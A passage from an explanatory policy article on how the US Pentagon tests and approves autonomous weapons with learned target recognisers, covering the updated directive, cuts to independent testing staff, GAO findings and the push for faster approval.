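The memorandum leaves the likely direction of the updated directive unclear. It criticises "undue bureaucracy" and directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also calls for rigorous testing and for systems that are reliable, robust and controllable, and some of its definitions are demanding. Robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, and radar recognisers performed very badly in new terrain. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. If the updated directive applied that definition to each flight, the munition might fail to meet it whenever it lost its link.

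The White House also asked for standard methods of testing and verifying national security AI, due by early October for internal review before any publication. These methods could supply some of the missing figures, although parts may be classified.

Congress has some oversight. The Pentagon must explain to lawmakers any changes to the directive and report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Congress could also write the directive's requirements into law, which would prevent a defence secretary from changing them alone. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved its own provisions on AI and autonomous weapons.

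### Fewer testers and weaker thresholds

The value of approval before deployment depends on the people who check the evidence. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office cut from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. Congress had created the office in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the services that buy them. Hegseth described much of its work as redundant and expected to save over $300 million a year. The services still run their own tests, but fewer independent experts now examine the results.

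A smaller office for responsible AI has similar problems. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the office had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The article also describes a survey in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. Still, a certificate for a learned recogniser loses much of its value if nobody watches for changes in the conditions it covers.

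Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that societies settled how much risk to accept from nuclear and defence systems through decades of safety engineering. They write that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have replaced those methods with vaguer terms and tests of their own, and have used fears of an arms race to justify lower safety thresholds. They want military AI to meet the established standards and the public to have a say in how much harm is acceptable.

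The argument mainly concerns foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, but part of it clearly applies to a small recogniser trained on tanks too. EASA currently accepts no learned component whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, while American weapons policy allows one if the right officials approve. AI companies are not solely to blame for this difference, because MIL-STD-882E let officials accept high risks long before the current AI boom.

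### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Pentagon argues that waiting also leads to deaths. In a January 2026 speech, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He applied the same reasoning to weapons that shoot down drones in a September memo, directing commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Legal reviews should take about ten days, and officials may grant interim approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

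The decision to test further should account for the harm caused by delay. Suppose a new defence against drones would save one soldier a month, and further testing would take three months. The tests might reveal a fault that would otherwise kill one person a month for a year. Three soldiers would die during the delay, and finding the fault would save twelve people, so the tests are worthwhile if the chance of finding such a fault is above one in four. The chance may be lower than that for a well-understood gun, but it could easily be higher for a recogniser in untested terrain.

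The memo also bars services from repeating a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to the Pentagon's announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. This sensibly avoids duplicate work, but for a learned weapon its effect depends largely on whether officials count retraining as a material change. Requiring a signed explanation only for refusals also pushes officials towards approval. Requiring one for approvals too would record why someone considered an untested risk manageable.

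Faster approval does not require less testing. The GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), which made 13 recommendations for Pentagon policy, found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development. Repeated testing would suit the recogniser, since developers could check each new version against a growing collection of difficult pictures. They would still need new pictures for the final test.

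The Pentagon's newest plan relies more on field experience. The officials who run Project Agincourt, Hegseth's programme to speed up the adoption of autonomous weapons, wrote in October that these systems "will not be declared ready on paper". The military will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which ones to buy in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. A Senate bill would give a proposed command for robotic and autonomous systems its own authority over operational tests (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*), so the organisation that wanted the weapons would also help to judge them.

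Combat exposes weaknesses that no test range would, but it is a poor way to measure false engagements, because each one in the data is an attack that approval should have prevented. Some will also be missing from the data, because a munition without a video link may leave no record of what it hit.
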